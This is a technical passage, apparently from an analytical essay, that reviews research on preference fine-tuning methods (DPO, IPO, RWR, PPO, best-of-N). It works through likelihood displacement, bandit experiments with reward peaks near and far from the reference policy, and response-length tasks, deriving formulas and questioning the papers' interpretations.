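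By the second half of the lemma, if $g_l\cdot g_w\le 0$ on average throughout training, the winner's likelihood ends up at least as high with the push-down as without it. Tajwar and colleagues call this mode-seeking, and when introducing the lemma they describe the freed probability as going disproportionately to the responses that are most likely under the current policy. On a far-peak task, those are the wrong responses.

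### When pushing down the loser raises the winner

For separate logits we can work out exactly when the condition holds. Descending on $\log\pi(l)$ with weight $c_2$ lowers the loser's logit by $\eta c_2(1-p_l)$ and raises every other logit $k$ by $\eta c_2\,p_k$. The winner's log-probability changes by its own logit step minus the probability-weighted average of all the steps:

$$\Delta\log\pi(w)=\eta\,c_2\Big[p_w-\Big(\sum_k p_k^2-p_l\Big)\Big]=\eta\,c_2\Big[p_w+p_l-\sum_k p_k^2\Big].$$

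Pushing down the rejected response therefore raises the winner's probability only if $\pi(w)+\pi(l)$ exceeds the sum of squared probabilities, which is the chance that two draws from the policy are identical. In the example, that chance is 0.818.

| Loser, with the short answer as winner | $\pi(w)+\pi(l)$ | Change in $\log\pi(\text{short})$ | Short answer after a step with $\eta c_2=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
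| Long | 0.91 | +0.092 | 1.09% |
| Medium | 0.10 | −0.718 | 0.45% |

Pushing down the long answer helps a little, but pushing down the medium one halves the probability of the short one. Pushing down the medium answer raises the other logits in proportion to their current probabilities, so the long answer's logit gains 0.90 and the short one's gains 0.01. Most of the probability the medium answer loses goes to the long answer, the worst of the three. If no response dominates the policy, the condition is easy to meet, but the benefit is small because it can't exceed $\eta c_2(p_w+p_l)$.

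A full contrastive update is less harmful than the push-down alone suggests, because DPO and IPO also push the winner up with the same weight. With separate logits, a single pair and equal weights, the combined change in the winner's log-probability is $\eta c\,(1-p_w+p_l)$, which is always positive.

The assumption of equal weights does not hold for every method. Tajwar and colleagues also tested best-of-N with an explicit negative gradient, which raises the likelihood of the best of ten responses and lowers that of each of the other nine, usually with the same weight. That loss has no lower bound, so they had to stop pushing down any response whose probability had fallen below a threshold. But ordinary DPO on one pair weights the two responses equally, so if the winner's likelihood falls, the cause must be parameters that the responses share.

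### What happened to the winners' likelihood

In practice, the probability of the preferred responses often does fall. Tajwar and colleagues used IPO to train a small transformer of 0.9 million parameters on a bandit problem, varying the number of prompts. With few prompts, the winners became more likely than under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the losers less likely. As the number of prompts grew, both became less likely, and the probability they lost went to responses outside the dataset. They relate this to the size of the dataset relative to the model's capacity.

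Limited model capacity seems an unlikely cause here. That bandit has 100 possible prompts, each a single token, and ten responses of ten tokens per prompt, so the dataset has at most 10,000 response tokens, about one for every 90 model parameters.

There is a simpler reason to expect a fall. Let $W$ be the distribution that the winners come from. The average change in their log-likelihood is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim W}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]=\mathrm{KL}(W\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(W\,\|\,\pi_\theta),$$

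so no method can raise it by more than $\mathrm{KL}(W\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. When each pair is two draws from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the winners are at most a best-of-2 selection, and the bound from Beirami and colleagues caps the rise at $\log 2-\tfrac12\approx0.19$ nats for an entire response. A model that memorises its training pairs can exceed this on those pairs, which is easier with few prompts, but on fresh pairs it cannot.

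In the three-answer example, the winners' average log-likelihood can rise by at most 0.003 nats, and at the tilted target it is 0.90 nats lower than at the start. About 88% of the winners are long answers, because long answers are mostly paired with each other, and a policy that moves to short answers has to make those winners less likely. On a far-peak task with pairs from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a fall in the winners' likelihood can therefore be a sign of success.

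On real preference data the two trends differed:

| Setup | DPO: winner | DPO: loser | Pref-FT: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm | falls | falls | rise |
| Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback | rises | falls | rise |

Tajwar and colleagues suggest that UltraFeedback's pairs are more distinct in meaning, since they often pair a GPT-4 answer with a GPT-3.5 one, and that the larger model can separate them. The source of the data would also explain the difference. Both responses in each AlpacaFarm pair came from the reference policy, which leaves almost no room for the winners' likelihood to rise, whereas the UltraFeedback winners came from other models. Model, dataset and reference policy all changed between the two runs, so we can't tell from them which of these explanations holds.

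My explanation doesn't fit the AlpacaFarm run perfectly either. For fresh pairs from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the average change in log-probability over winners and losers together is $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which is never positive. But Pref-FT raised the log-probability of both, so the tracked pairs must have differed somewhat from fresh draws, for example in their sampling settings.

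### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The preference loss falls, and so does the average log-probability of the preferred responses. They call the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse. This distinction matters more than the fall itself, since in the example above the probability goes to better answers.

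Their simplest experiment removes most of the suspected causes. They trained three models to give the preferred one-word answer when asked whether they agreed with a statement, then ran DPO on a single prompt with one-token responses. The probability of the preferred token dropped by at least 0.21 in every case. In Llama-3-8B, training "Yes" over "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, and the lost probability went to variants of "Yes". In OLMo-1B, training "No" over "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained. IPO gave similar results.

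Razin and colleagues present this as a stark contrast with earlier work, including Tajwar and colleagues' capacity explanation. Training on a single prompt shows that neither capacity nor dataset size is a necessary cause. But Tajwar and colleagues also listed similarity between the preferred and rejected responses among the causes, and Chen and colleagues group the two papers together for that reason.

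A language model scores each token by multiplying a hidden vector, which summarises the text so far, with a fixed vector for that token. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector, which raises the score of any token that points the same way. Suppose the hidden vector and the token vectors are single numbers, and each token's number measures how affirmative the word is: +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". The difference between "No" and "Never" is then +1, which points towards "Yes". If the three words start with probabilities of 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, raising the hidden number by 1 changes them to 0.46, 0.53 and 0.01. This makes "No" more likely relative to "Never", as the loss is meant to do, but it raises the probability of "Yes" the most.

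For any model with shared parameters, one contrastive step on a pair changes the loser's probability in proportion to $g_l\cdot g_w-\|g_l\|^2$ (*Stable Preference Optimization*, 2025), where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the winner's and loser's gradients. By the same expansion, the winner's log-likelihood changes in proportion to $\|g_w\|^2-g_l\cdot g_w$. The winner's likelihood therefore falls when the two gradients point in similar directions and the loser's is longer.

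Razin and colleagues turn this into a score they can compute for each pair before training. Their centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) sums the hidden vectors over all tokens of each response and takes

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\Big\langle\sum_k h^{w}_k,\ \sum_{k'} h^{l}_{k'}\Big\rangle-\Big\|\sum_k h^{w}_k\Big\|^2.$$

They trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs from five points in the ranking by CHES. The higher a set's CHES score, the more the likelihood of its preferred responses fell, with no exceptions in the ordering, and in the low-scoring sets that likelihood rose. The edit distance between the two responses, which had been proposed earlier as a predictor, did not predict the falls. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a consistent result: one training step on a single pair made the preferred response more likely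 and the rejected response less likely, barely changed the likelihood of an unrelated response, and raised the likelihood of responses similar in meaning to the preferred one.

In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response is often longer than the preferred one, because the hidden vectors of different responses nearly always have positive inner products, and a longer rejected response adds more of them to the score. A task that rewards brevity produces such pairs. By this account, DPO should lower the likelihood of the preferred responses on that task, which does no harm if the probability goes to even shorter answers.

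Pushing down rejected responses did harm when Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. They drew two responses per prompt from the model itself and preferred refusals. DPO then reduced the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. For over 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals, so the loss pushed down good answers. Tajwar and colleagues advise that a negative gradient may be unnecessary for near-peak tasks with high data overlap, but in this task, which was of that kind, it was harmful. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores raised the refusal rate instead.

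The DPO loss itself also leaves room for displacement. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, show that the same loss follows from a defective version of the objective, in which the KL charge applies only to responses in the dataset. Suppose some response outside the dataset has a reward $r_{\max}$ at least as high as any inside it. With $t=\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, the optimum for a response $y$ in the dataset satisfies

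$$\beta\,(\log t+1)=r(y)-r_{\max}\le 0,$$

so $t\le 1/e$. Both winner and loser end at no more than 37% of their reference probability. This is an optimum that the loss cannot distinguish from the intended one, and the result does not show that training finds it. Their alternative, SquaredPO, uses a penalty whose minimum is at $t=1$. It strengthens the effective charge on a response as that response becomes rarer. In their tests on summarisation with Llama-3-8B-Instruct it reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO.

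A more common remedy is to add a Pref-FT term to the contrastive loss. This prevented the drop in the refusal experiment, though filtering the data raised refusals more. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that such a term largely suppressed the fall in the winners' likelihood, but it did not test whether the fall would have occurred without the term. On a far-peak task, if the pairs come from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, most winners are ordinary responses, and a term that keeps them likely also hinders the policy from moving toward the peak.

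## The bandit experiments with two reward peaks

Tajwar and colleagues first test their claim on two versions of a bandit problem, which differ only in their known reward. Under the first reward, R1, the best responses consist of tokens that the reference policy seldom produces, while under the second, R2, they consist of tokens it produces often.

### The design

A prompt is one token from a vocabulary of 100, and a response is a sequence of ten tokens from the same vocabulary. That allows $100^{10}=10^{20}$ responses, which Tajwar and colleagues call a "combinatorial response space". With the tokens numbered 0 to 99, the reward of a response is the average of ten token rewards:

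$$r(y)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}R(y_i),\qquad R_1(a)=e^{-((a-70)/10)^2},\qquad R_2(a)=e^{-((a-20)/10)^2}.$$

The maximum reward is 1, for a response that repeats token 70 (or token 20, under R2) ten times. A token ten places from the peak scores 0.37, and one twenty places away scores 0.02. The prompt has no effect on the reward.

To build the reference policy, Tajwar and colleagues drew 10,000 numbers from a Cauchy distribution, a bell-like curve with heavy tails, centred at −0.7 with scale 0.4. They clipped the numbers to the interval from −1 to 1, divided the interval into 100 equal bins, and set each token's probability to the share of numbers in its bin. The distribution's centre falls at token 15, five tokens from R2's peak and 55 from R1's.

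The policy is the small transformer from the previous section, first trained to match the reference policy and then trained with each method. All methods used ten sampled responses per prompt ($N=10$), the Adam optimiser and five random seeds. Each experiment used the best of ten learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.3. Offline runs took 100 gradient steps on a fixed set of responses from the reference policy. On-policy runs used ten prompts and drew new responses from the current policy 100 times, with $T$ gradient steps after each draw.

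Best-of-N keeps one of the ten responses. IPO forms a pair from every two responses with different rewards, up to 45 pairs per prompt. RWR keeps all ten and weights them by $e^{\bar r/\beta}$, where $\bar r$ is the normalised reward and $\beta$ is usually 0.1. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response whose reward is one standard deviation higher than another's gets about 22,000 ($e^{10}$) times as much weight, so RWR in this bandit trains almost entirely on the few best responses in the batch.

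### How far away the far peak is

We can calculate each peak's distance from the Cauchy distribution, but the result depends on how we treat draws outside the interval, which are about 37% of the total. Clipping in the usual sense moves these draws to the end bins, which makes token 0 the most common token, at about 31%. This fits the instruction to divide each bin's count by 10,000, because the probabilities then sum to one. If we instead dropped these draws and rescaled the rest, every token between the end bins would be 1.6 times as likely. The table gives the values with clipping, followed in brackets by the values with the draws dropped.

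| Under the reference policy | R1 (peak at token 70) | R2 (peak at token 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the peak token | 0.18% (0.29%) | 1.5% (2.3%) |
| Tokens within ten places of the peak | 3.9% (6.3%) | 29% (46%) |
| Average reward of a response | 0.034 (0.053) | 0.25 (0.38) |
| Average reward of the best of ten responses | 0.12 (0.16) | 0.43 (0.57) |
| Chance that a response earns 0.8 or more | about $10^{-14}$ ($10^{-12}$) | about $3\times10^{-6}$ ($2\times10^{-4}$) |

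The last two rows are approximations that treat the ten tokens as independent draws.

A single token near R1's peak is only mildly unlikely. About a third of reference responses contain at least one token within ten places of 70, and about 98% of prompts have one among their ten responses. A dataset with all 100 prompts has 1,000 responses and 10,000 tokens, and nearly 400 of those tokens are near the peak. R1 therefore tests the case where the right tokens are less likely but still present in the data.

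In an experiment of this size, sampling whole responses from the reference policy would never produce one with an R1 reward of 0.8. Even R2's peak is far from the reference policy by this measure, since only about three responses in a million earn 0.8. Tajwar and colleagues describe R2's optimum as roughly aligned with the mode of the reference policy, which is true of its tokens but not of complete responses.

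### Offline training with and without a push-down

The offline comparison covers best-of-N, RWR, IPO and best-of-N with an explicit negative gradient on the nine rejected responses. On R1, IPO and best-of-N with the negative gradient learned better policies than RWR and best-of-N alone. IPO also had a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence from the reference policy. A separate table lists offline IPO's final reward on R1 as 0.82 (0.04), where the figure in brackets is presumably a standard error over seeds. A response earns 0.82 if all its tokens are four or five places from token 70.

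The estimates above show why plain best-of-N was unlikely to do well. Even a perfect fit to the selected responses would earn only 0.12 on R1, or 0.16 on the second reading. A network that learned only how often each token occurs in those responses would earn the same, because the reward is an average over tokens. On R2 the estimate is 0.43, or 0.57 on the second reading. This agrees with the experiments, where best-of-N did better on R2 than on R1 but still did worse than IPO on R2.

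The second of these results fits poorly with a sharp rule, because R2 was meant to be the case in which likelihood training is good enough. Adding the negative gradient to best-of-N also improved it significantly on both rewards. But IPO's advantage over RWR, the best likelihood method on R2, was smaller there than on R1. RWR may have beaten best-of-N because its steep weights select the best responses from the whole batch instead of one per prompt, which does no harm when the reward ignores the prompt.

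Comparing best-of-N with and without the negative gradient is more informative than comparing best-of-N with IPO, because only the negative gradient changes. IPO also learns from more data, with up to 45 comparisons per prompt against one response for best-of-N. Adding the negative gradient to best-of-N nearly closed the gap to IPO, so this term accounts for much of IPO's advantage in this bandit.

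Tajwar and colleagues also tried a version in which a response is a single token. In that version, best-of-N beat IPO on R2. They suggest that likelihood methods do well enough there because the response space is much smaller. The arithmetic supports this explanation. With one token, about 13% of reference responses earn 0.8 or more, and the best of ten earns about 0.87 on average, compared with 0.43 with ten tokens. Only the one-token version of R2 is therefore a near-peak task in the full sense.

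This explains why best-of-N does well with one token, but not why it beats IPO. At its exact optimum, IPO with the paper's setting would be slightly more selective than best-of-ten. Its worse result must come from finite data, short training or unstable optimisation, but the paper gives too little detail to tell which.

### How contrastive training goes beyond its data

Offline IPO scored 0.82 although its training responses averaged about 0.03 and the best of ten averaged 0.12. A simplified version of R1 helps explain how this is possible. In this version, a token is "good" if it is near the peak, the reference policy produces good tokens 4% of the time, and a response's reward is the share of its ten tokens that are good.

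Suppose the policy can change only one number, a score $s$ that raises the log-odds of good tokens at every position. Compare a winner that has $d$ more good tokens than the loser. The gap $g_\theta$ that IPO trains is then simply $d\,s$. At $\tau=0.05$ IPO aims for a gap of 10 nats in every pair, but the pairs differ in $d$, so no single $s$ satisfies them all, and the least-squares compromise is

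$$s=10\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[d]}{\mathbb{E}[d^2]}\approx10\times\frac{0.568}{0.768}\approx7.4.$$

In 77% of the pairs, the winner has one good token and the loser has none. In these pairs, a single good token is an advantage, and IPO applies the same advantage to all ten positions at once. The odds of a good token rise from 1 to 24 to about 68 to 1, so good tokens make up 98.6% of the output. The chance that all ten tokens are good rises from $10^{-14}$ to about 86%, even though a dataset of 1,000 responses would rarely include one with five or more good tokens.

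| Simplified R1, perfect fit | Good tokens | KL from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ per response |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 4% | 0 |
| Best-of-ten | 15% | 0.9 nats |
| IPO at $\tau=0.05$ | 98.6% | 31 nats |

Best-of-ten stops at 15% because it matches only how often the selected responses contain good tokens, while IPO continues until it reaches its margin. The large KL in the last row matches the experiments by Tajwar and colleagues, in which methods with a negative gradient moved much further from the reference policy.

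Training makes both the winners and the losers far less likely. The log-probability of a winner with one good token falls by about 35 nats and that of a loser with none by about 42, which leaves the gap of 7.4. If training teaches the policy a rule about tokens, as in this simplified model, most of the responses outside the dataset that gained probability in the runs with many prompts are better ones.

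The push-down produces this result only with the shared score. If each of the $10^{20}$ responses had its own logit, IPO's optimum with unlimited pairs would be proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{20F(y)}$, where $F(y)$ is the share of reference responses that $y$ beats. After normalisation, no response could be more than 20 times as likely as under the reference policy. The average reward on R1 would be about 0.15, close to that of best-of-20. The rise from there to 0.82 comes from generalisation across tokens, which is easy here because the reward treats every position alike.

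*DPO Meets PPO* (2024) proves that a learner given only a score for each whole response must try every possible response, while a learner given a reward for each token needs far fewer samples. The first result assumes that a learner can't use one response's score to predict another's. Under that assumption, this bandit would require $10^{20}$ trials, because its learners receive only whole-response scores or rankings. But the score here is the average of the token rewards, so a learner that knew this could work out all 100 token rewards from 100 responses, each repeating one token ten times.

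*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) compared several training methods on tasks with ten-token responses and two kinds of reward. The first kind gave credit for each correct token regardless of position, and every method except PPO eventually reached 1% error on all the tasks. The second gave credit only up to the first mistake, and both PPO and GRPO failed to converge on any of the four tasks. GRPO is a policy-gradient method that scores each response against others for the same prompt. These tasks have a vocabulary of only two tokens, so they provide little evidence about far peaks, but they keep the length fixed and change only how the reward combines tokens. R1 and R2 are both of the first, easier kind.

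### Sampling from the current policy

On-policy training can use the additive reward in another way. In the simplified version of R1, the trainer can repeat best-of-ten, sampling from the updated policy each time and then updating the policy to match how often good tokens appear in the winning responses.

| Round of best-of-ten | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good tokens | 4% | 15% | 34% | 57% | 80% | 97% |

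Five rounds need only 50 responses per prompt and no negative gradient. The policy improves by combining good tokens from different winners into new responses, which the next round can select. If it reproduced the winning responses exactly, the five rounds would amount to best-of-100,000 on the reference policy, and the best response would have only about five good tokens out of ten.

Tajwar and colleagues ran best-of-N on the bandit problem with a fixed total amount of data and varied how much of it they drew from each version of the policy. Small, frequent batches from recent policies gave better performance and faster convergence on both rewards. Sampling less often slowed learning substantially on R1, which has the more distant peak, but did much less harm on R2. This supports the claim that on-policy sampling matters more when the peak is further away.

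The final rewards on R1 were:

| Method | On-policy sampling | Reward on R1 (brackets as in the paper) |
|---|---|---|
| IPO, offline | no | 0.82 (0.04) |
| RWR | yes | 0.88 (0.01) |
| PPO | yes | 0.92 (0.01) |
| IPO, on-policy | yes | 0.92 (0.01) |

On-policy RWR never pushes responses down, yet it scored at least as well as offline IPO. Its lead of 0.06 is only about one and a half times the standard error, if the bracketed numbers are standard errors, so it may be noise. Still, likelihood training can clearly reach R1's far peak when it keeps drawing new samples. On-policy RWR scored 0.04 below PPO and on-policy IPO, a gap of almost three standard errors. This may be because RWR lacks a negative gradient, because its steep weights leave few effective samples per batch and can settle the policy on tokens a few places from the peak, or both.

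PPO scores better than the slow start of policy gradients in the earlier bandits would suggest, partly because the first batch on R1 already contains good tokens. With ten prompts and ten responses each, a batch has 1,000 tokens, about 39 of which lie within ten places of token 70. A response with one such token gets a higher reward than a response with none, so PPO receives a useful signal from the start. Adam also helps because it divides each parameter's step by the recent size of that parameter's gradient, so small gradients for rare tokens count for more than under the plain gradient descent of Theorem 6.5. PPO would have neither advantage if the peak gave a reward only when all ten tokens were right.

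On-policy IPO converged faster than offline IPO and reached a better policy on both R1 and R2. Tajwar and colleagues conclude that on-policy sampling and the negative gradient complement each other, because fresh samples cover more of the response space while a contrastive loss gives a stronger signal from each batch. The final rewards on R1 support a narrower claim, that on-policy sampling improved IPO by 0.10 and that on-policy IPO did no better than PPO.

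The experiments also varied how many gradient steps reuse each batch. With on-policy RWR, more steps generally slowed convergence, but training was faster with five steps than with two, and with ten than with seven. This irregular pattern comes from five seeds and is hard to interpret. Choosing a learning rate separately for each setting could produce it.

### What the design leaves out

The reward in this bandit is exact, but language-model training first has to learn a reward model, whose errors could cancel or even reverse the gain from fresh samples. Li, Xu and Yu (2023) study learned rewards in *Policy Optimization in RLHF*, using linear and neural bandits. In their experiments, training on responses outside the preference data was key to making use of the reward model's ability to generalise. This also favours on-policy sampling, but the benefit comes from the generalisation of a learned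 reward, which is absent when the reward is exact.

The on-policy methods also had up to ten times as much true reward information as the offline ones. With the settings in the appendix, an on-policy run scores 10,000 responses (10 prompts × 10 responses × 100 rounds), while an offline run with all 100 prompts has only 1,000. Unlike in language-model training, every extra sample brings a new, exact reward. It is unclear how much of on-policy IPO's advantage comes from this extra information. An offline run with 10,000 scored responses from the reference policy would help separate its effect from that of on-policy sampling.

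Because the reward ignores the prompt, a network that learns which tokens are good for one prompt has learned it for all of them. Real prompts differ in what counts as a good answer, so a model may wrongly apply a preference learned on one prompt to another.

Each reward also has a single peak, so the bandit can't show whether a method concentrates on some good responses and neglects others. Mode-seeking and mode-covering methods could differ here only in how tightly their tokens cluster around one point. The bandit can show that one method moves probability to a distant peak faster than another, but not that mode-seeking is the reason. Testing that would require two separate peaks with equal rewards and a measure of how much probability each receives.

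The methods also differ in how strongly they keep the policy close to the reference. In the appendix, the REINFORCE and PPO losses have no KL penalty, while IPO is constrained through $\tau$ and RWR through $\beta$. The methods therefore have different optima, and differences in final reward partly reflect these settings. The plots of reward against KL give a fairer comparison, and IPO also outperformed the likelihood methods on R1 in those plots.

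Finally, the bandit does not vary data overlap, which is as high as it can be because every offline dataset is sampled from the reference policy. The explicit negative gradient still helped, so its benefit does not depend on skewed data, although the practical advice from Tajwar and colleagues might suggest that it does.

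## The response-length experiments with language models

In the bandit problem, every method had access to the exact reward. Tajwar and colleagues then trained a language model on three tasks whose reward depends only on the length of the answer. They could still measure the true reward, but the on-policy methods had to use a reward model trained on preference pairs. The policy was apparently Pythia-1.4B and the reward model Pythia-410M.

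### Min, Mode and Skew Length

In Min Length the shorter of two answers wins, so the best answer is an empty one. In Mode Length the answer closer to 203 in length, the dataset average, wins. Skew Length keeps the rule of Min Length but changes the data. With 95% probability, the experimenters cut an answer to a length drawn from an exponential distribution, which produces mostly short lengths. They left the rest as the reference policy wrote them. If they cut each answer independently, about 90% of the pairs contain two cut answers and one pair in 400 contains two uncut ones.

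The paper labels these lengths as words but caps every answer at 256 new tokens. Since 203 English words usually take about 270 tokens, the lengths are probably in tokens.

| | Data resemble the reference policy's answers | Data differ from them |
|---|---|---|
| Peak likely under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | Mode Length | no task |
| Peak unlikely under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | Min Length | Skew Length |

Skew Length has low data overlap only in the sense that its lengths are distributed differently. If overlap is taken literally, as the average density of the data under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, its overlap is higher than Min Length's. For example, if each token has probability 0.5 and the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stopping where the answer was cut off, a five-token fragment has probability $3\times10^{-6}$, far more than an ordinary 200-token answer. The skew also makes the test easier, because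 it fills the dataset with answers near the reward peak. A dataset of unusually long answers would be a harder test with equally low overlap.

The paper does not test the reward of Mode Length with the data of Skew Length, so its advice that offline supervised methods can work well when the peak is near is untested in the case where it looks most likely to fail. If the cut answers in that combination averaged 40 tokens, the winner would usually be the longer answer of the pair, and the winners would average about 75 tokens. Pref-FT would then pull the policy from 203 tokens, which was already right, down towards 75.

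### Offline training on the three tasks

On Min Length and Skew Length, DPO produced much shorter answers than Pref-FT and offline RWR. On Mode Length, all three did about equally well.

A simplified model of length accounts for the result on Min Length. Suppose the policy stops with the same probability $h$ at every position, including the first. An average length of 203 tokens then requires $h=1/204$, or 0.49%. Pref-FT trains on the shorter of two answers. If both answers come from this policy, the shorter one ends with probability $1-(1-h)^2$ at each position.

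| Simplified Min Length, perfect fit | Chance of stopping at each position | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.49% | 203 |
| Pref-FT | 0.98% | 101 |
| Best-of-10 | 4.8% | 20 |
| DPO | rises towards 100% | falls towards 0 |

Pref-FT's usual limit of a doubling applies here to the chance of stopping, so the average length halves and stays there. For DPO, take a pair in which the loser is $d$ tokens longer than the winner. The gap that DPO widens is

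$$g_\theta=d\,\log\frac{1-h_{\text{ref}}}{1-h}.$$

It grows without limit as $h$ approaches 1. Since the shorter answer always wins, the DPO loss keeps favoring shorter answers until they are empty. For a pair that differs by 20 tokens, with $\beta=0.1$, the push toward shorter answers is still about 40% as strong as it was initially when the average answer is one token long.

On Mode Length, the reference policy's responses already average 203 in length, so a method can improve only by making the lengths vary less. With so little to learn, most sensible methods would nearly tie, including ones that fail on other tasks. The tie is therefore only weak evidence that supervised methods are good enough near the peak.

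### Fresh and stale samples

To test on-policy sampling, Tajwar and colleagues used 64 answers per update and varied how many they drew at a time, from 64 to 256. With 256, the policy is updated four times before it samples again, so the last update uses answers from a policy three updates old. Each answer is used in only one update, so after the same number of updates, all runs have drawn about the same number of answers and differ only in how old the answers were when used.

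On Min Length, PPO reached shorter answers with smaller draws, and the reward model's score rose faster. On Skew Length, the runs with smaller draws also did better, with much larger gaps in the reward model's score at any given update. On Mode Length, the size of the draw made almost no difference to PPO. RWR and REINFORCE followed the same pattern, apart from some unstable runs, which on Mode Length sometimes included those with smaller draws.

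This is the best support in the length experiments for the claim about on-policy sampling, because only one thing varies and the effect appears on both far-peak tasks but not on the near-peak one. The reservation about Mode Length applies here as well, though, because the policy already starts near the peak on that task, so stale samples can hardly slow it down.

Answers also fall behind the current policy when it trains on them several times, but this did less harm. On Min Length, PPO did about as well with eight passes over each batch as with one. On-policy best-of-N did better with two passes than with one, but too many passes hurt it. On Skew Length, two or four passes worked better than one, but eight made PPO unstable. The paper attributes PPO's tolerance for repeated passes to its clipping. A likelihood loss has no clipping, so old answers pull the policy back towards the version that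 generated them.

### Final lengths and running times

The paper gives final lengths for four methods, with the time each run needed to converge on one A40 graphics processor:

| Method | Min Length | Time | Skew Length | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 1.0 (0.0) | 1.3 h | 11.8 (14.0) | 0.12 h |
| PPO | 20.5 (25.4) | 4.84 h | 15.8 (11.1) | 7.26 h |
| On-policy RWR | 65.5 (36.7) | 15.5 h | 15.8 (9.3) | 15.5 h |
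| On-policy DPO | 1.0 (0.0) | 0.4 h | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.4 h |

The caption does not explain the bracketed numbers, which are presumably standard errors or standard deviations over runs. They are large in either case. PPO leads RWR by 45 tokens on Min Length, with spreads of 25 and 37, and the differences among the first three methods on Skew Length are much smaller than their spreads. Only on-policy DPO is consistently near the optimum on both tasks, and it did so on Skew Length by producing empty responses.

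The Skew Length results support the view that on-policy sampling and the negative gradient complement each other, since neither offline DPO nor on-policy RWR came close to on-policy DPO. The Min Length results do not support it, because offline DPO reached the same final length as on-policy DPO. Fresh samples saved time in that experiment but did not improve the result.

The averages also don't support the advice that a negative gradient helps most when the data are skewed. The paper classifies PPO as having a negative gradient and on-policy RWR as having none. On Min Length, where the data resemble the reference policy's answers, PPO wrote much shorter answers than on-policy RWR, but on Skew Length the two tied at 15.8. The spreads are wide enough that this pattern could be chance.

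Offline DPO did worse on Skew Length than on Min Length, although the Skew Length data contain far more short answers. The paper comments that the policy must move far from the reference on this task. But Min Length requires the same move, so the difference must come from the data. The experiments do not show which property of the data causes it.

The time savings depend partly on the task. On-policy methods generate their own training data, and a one-token answer takes almost no time to generate. On-policy DPO's answers quickly became shorter, which sped up its sampling, while PPO and RWR kept generating longer ones. On a task where good answers have 200 tokens, sampling would stay slow throughout training.

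On-policy data does not help DPO on every model. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, an ICLR 2026 paper, reports that on-policy data was three times as effective as static data for Llama-3 but 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr.

### Why the mode-seeking label does not rank the methods

The paper classifies PPO, on-policy RWR and offline DPO as mode-seeking, although only PPO clearly is. On Min Length, offline DPO finished at 1.0, ahead of PPO at 20.5 and on-policy RWR at 65.5. If mode-seeking were what moved probability to a distant peak, PPO should have done at least as well as offline DPO.

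On-policy likelihood training has no limit that would explain RWR's result. In the simplified model, seven rounds of training on the shorter of two newly sampled answers would reduce the average length from 203 to about 1 if each round fitted its data perfectly.

A faulty reward model is also unlikely to be the cause. On-policy DPO ranked its samples with a reward model and still reached the shortest answers, so the reward model must have ranked answers well enough even at lengths far below those in the Min Length data.

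The methods differ in how they use the reward model's scores. Training on pairs fixes rewards only up to an additive constant for each prompt, and these constants can differ between prompts. PPO and RWR drew one answer per prompt in these experiments, so they compared scores across prompts, and the differing constants acted as noise. The noise affects RWR most because RWR puts the score in an exponent. PPO also trains a value function, which can learn each prompt's typical score and subtract it. On-policy DPO compares answers to the same prompt, so the constants cancel. These differences would produce the order of the methods on Min Length but not the tie on Skew Length, and the paper doesn't test this explanation.

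PPO is also more tightly constrained. It has a KL penalty whose weight starts at 0.2 and adjusts during training to hold the policy near a set divergence from the reference. DPO has a $\beta$ as well, but when the labels always favour the shorter answer, $\beta$ only slows the shift toward shorter answers. The two methods therefore aim at different policies, and some of PPO's remaining 20 tokens may be due to the KL penalty.

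A similar difference appeared on real preference data, but in the opposite direction. In *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024), DPO lengthened the model's answers by 110 tokens and PPO by 75. PPO still performed better in the evaluation, so a larger change in length does not guarantee a better policy when the reward also depends on other qualities.

### Length as a single direction

In the simplified model, one number controls length, and every pair pushes it the same way. A pair with 190 and 210 tokens teaches the policy to stop earlier, just as a pair with 10 and 30 tokens does. The model does not need to see a short answer to learn to write one. The peak is also closer than it looks: an empty answer has a probability of one in 204, which puts it only 5.3 nats from the reference policy. (A real model almost never ends an answer before starting it, so the true distance is larger.)

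Real models extrapolate along length in much the same way. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train a Pythia model of 2.8 billion parameters on two datasets where human judges slightly favoured longer answers. In the dialogue dataset, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. The trained models wrote answers about twice as long on average, well outside the range of the data. DPO's implied reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the datasets, but length explained 30 to 46% of the variance in that reward on the policy's own answers.

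The form of the implied reward may be part of the reason. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an argument that this reward is a sum over tokens and so grows with sequence length. The formula for $g_\theta$ above has the same property, since the gap is proportional to $d$.

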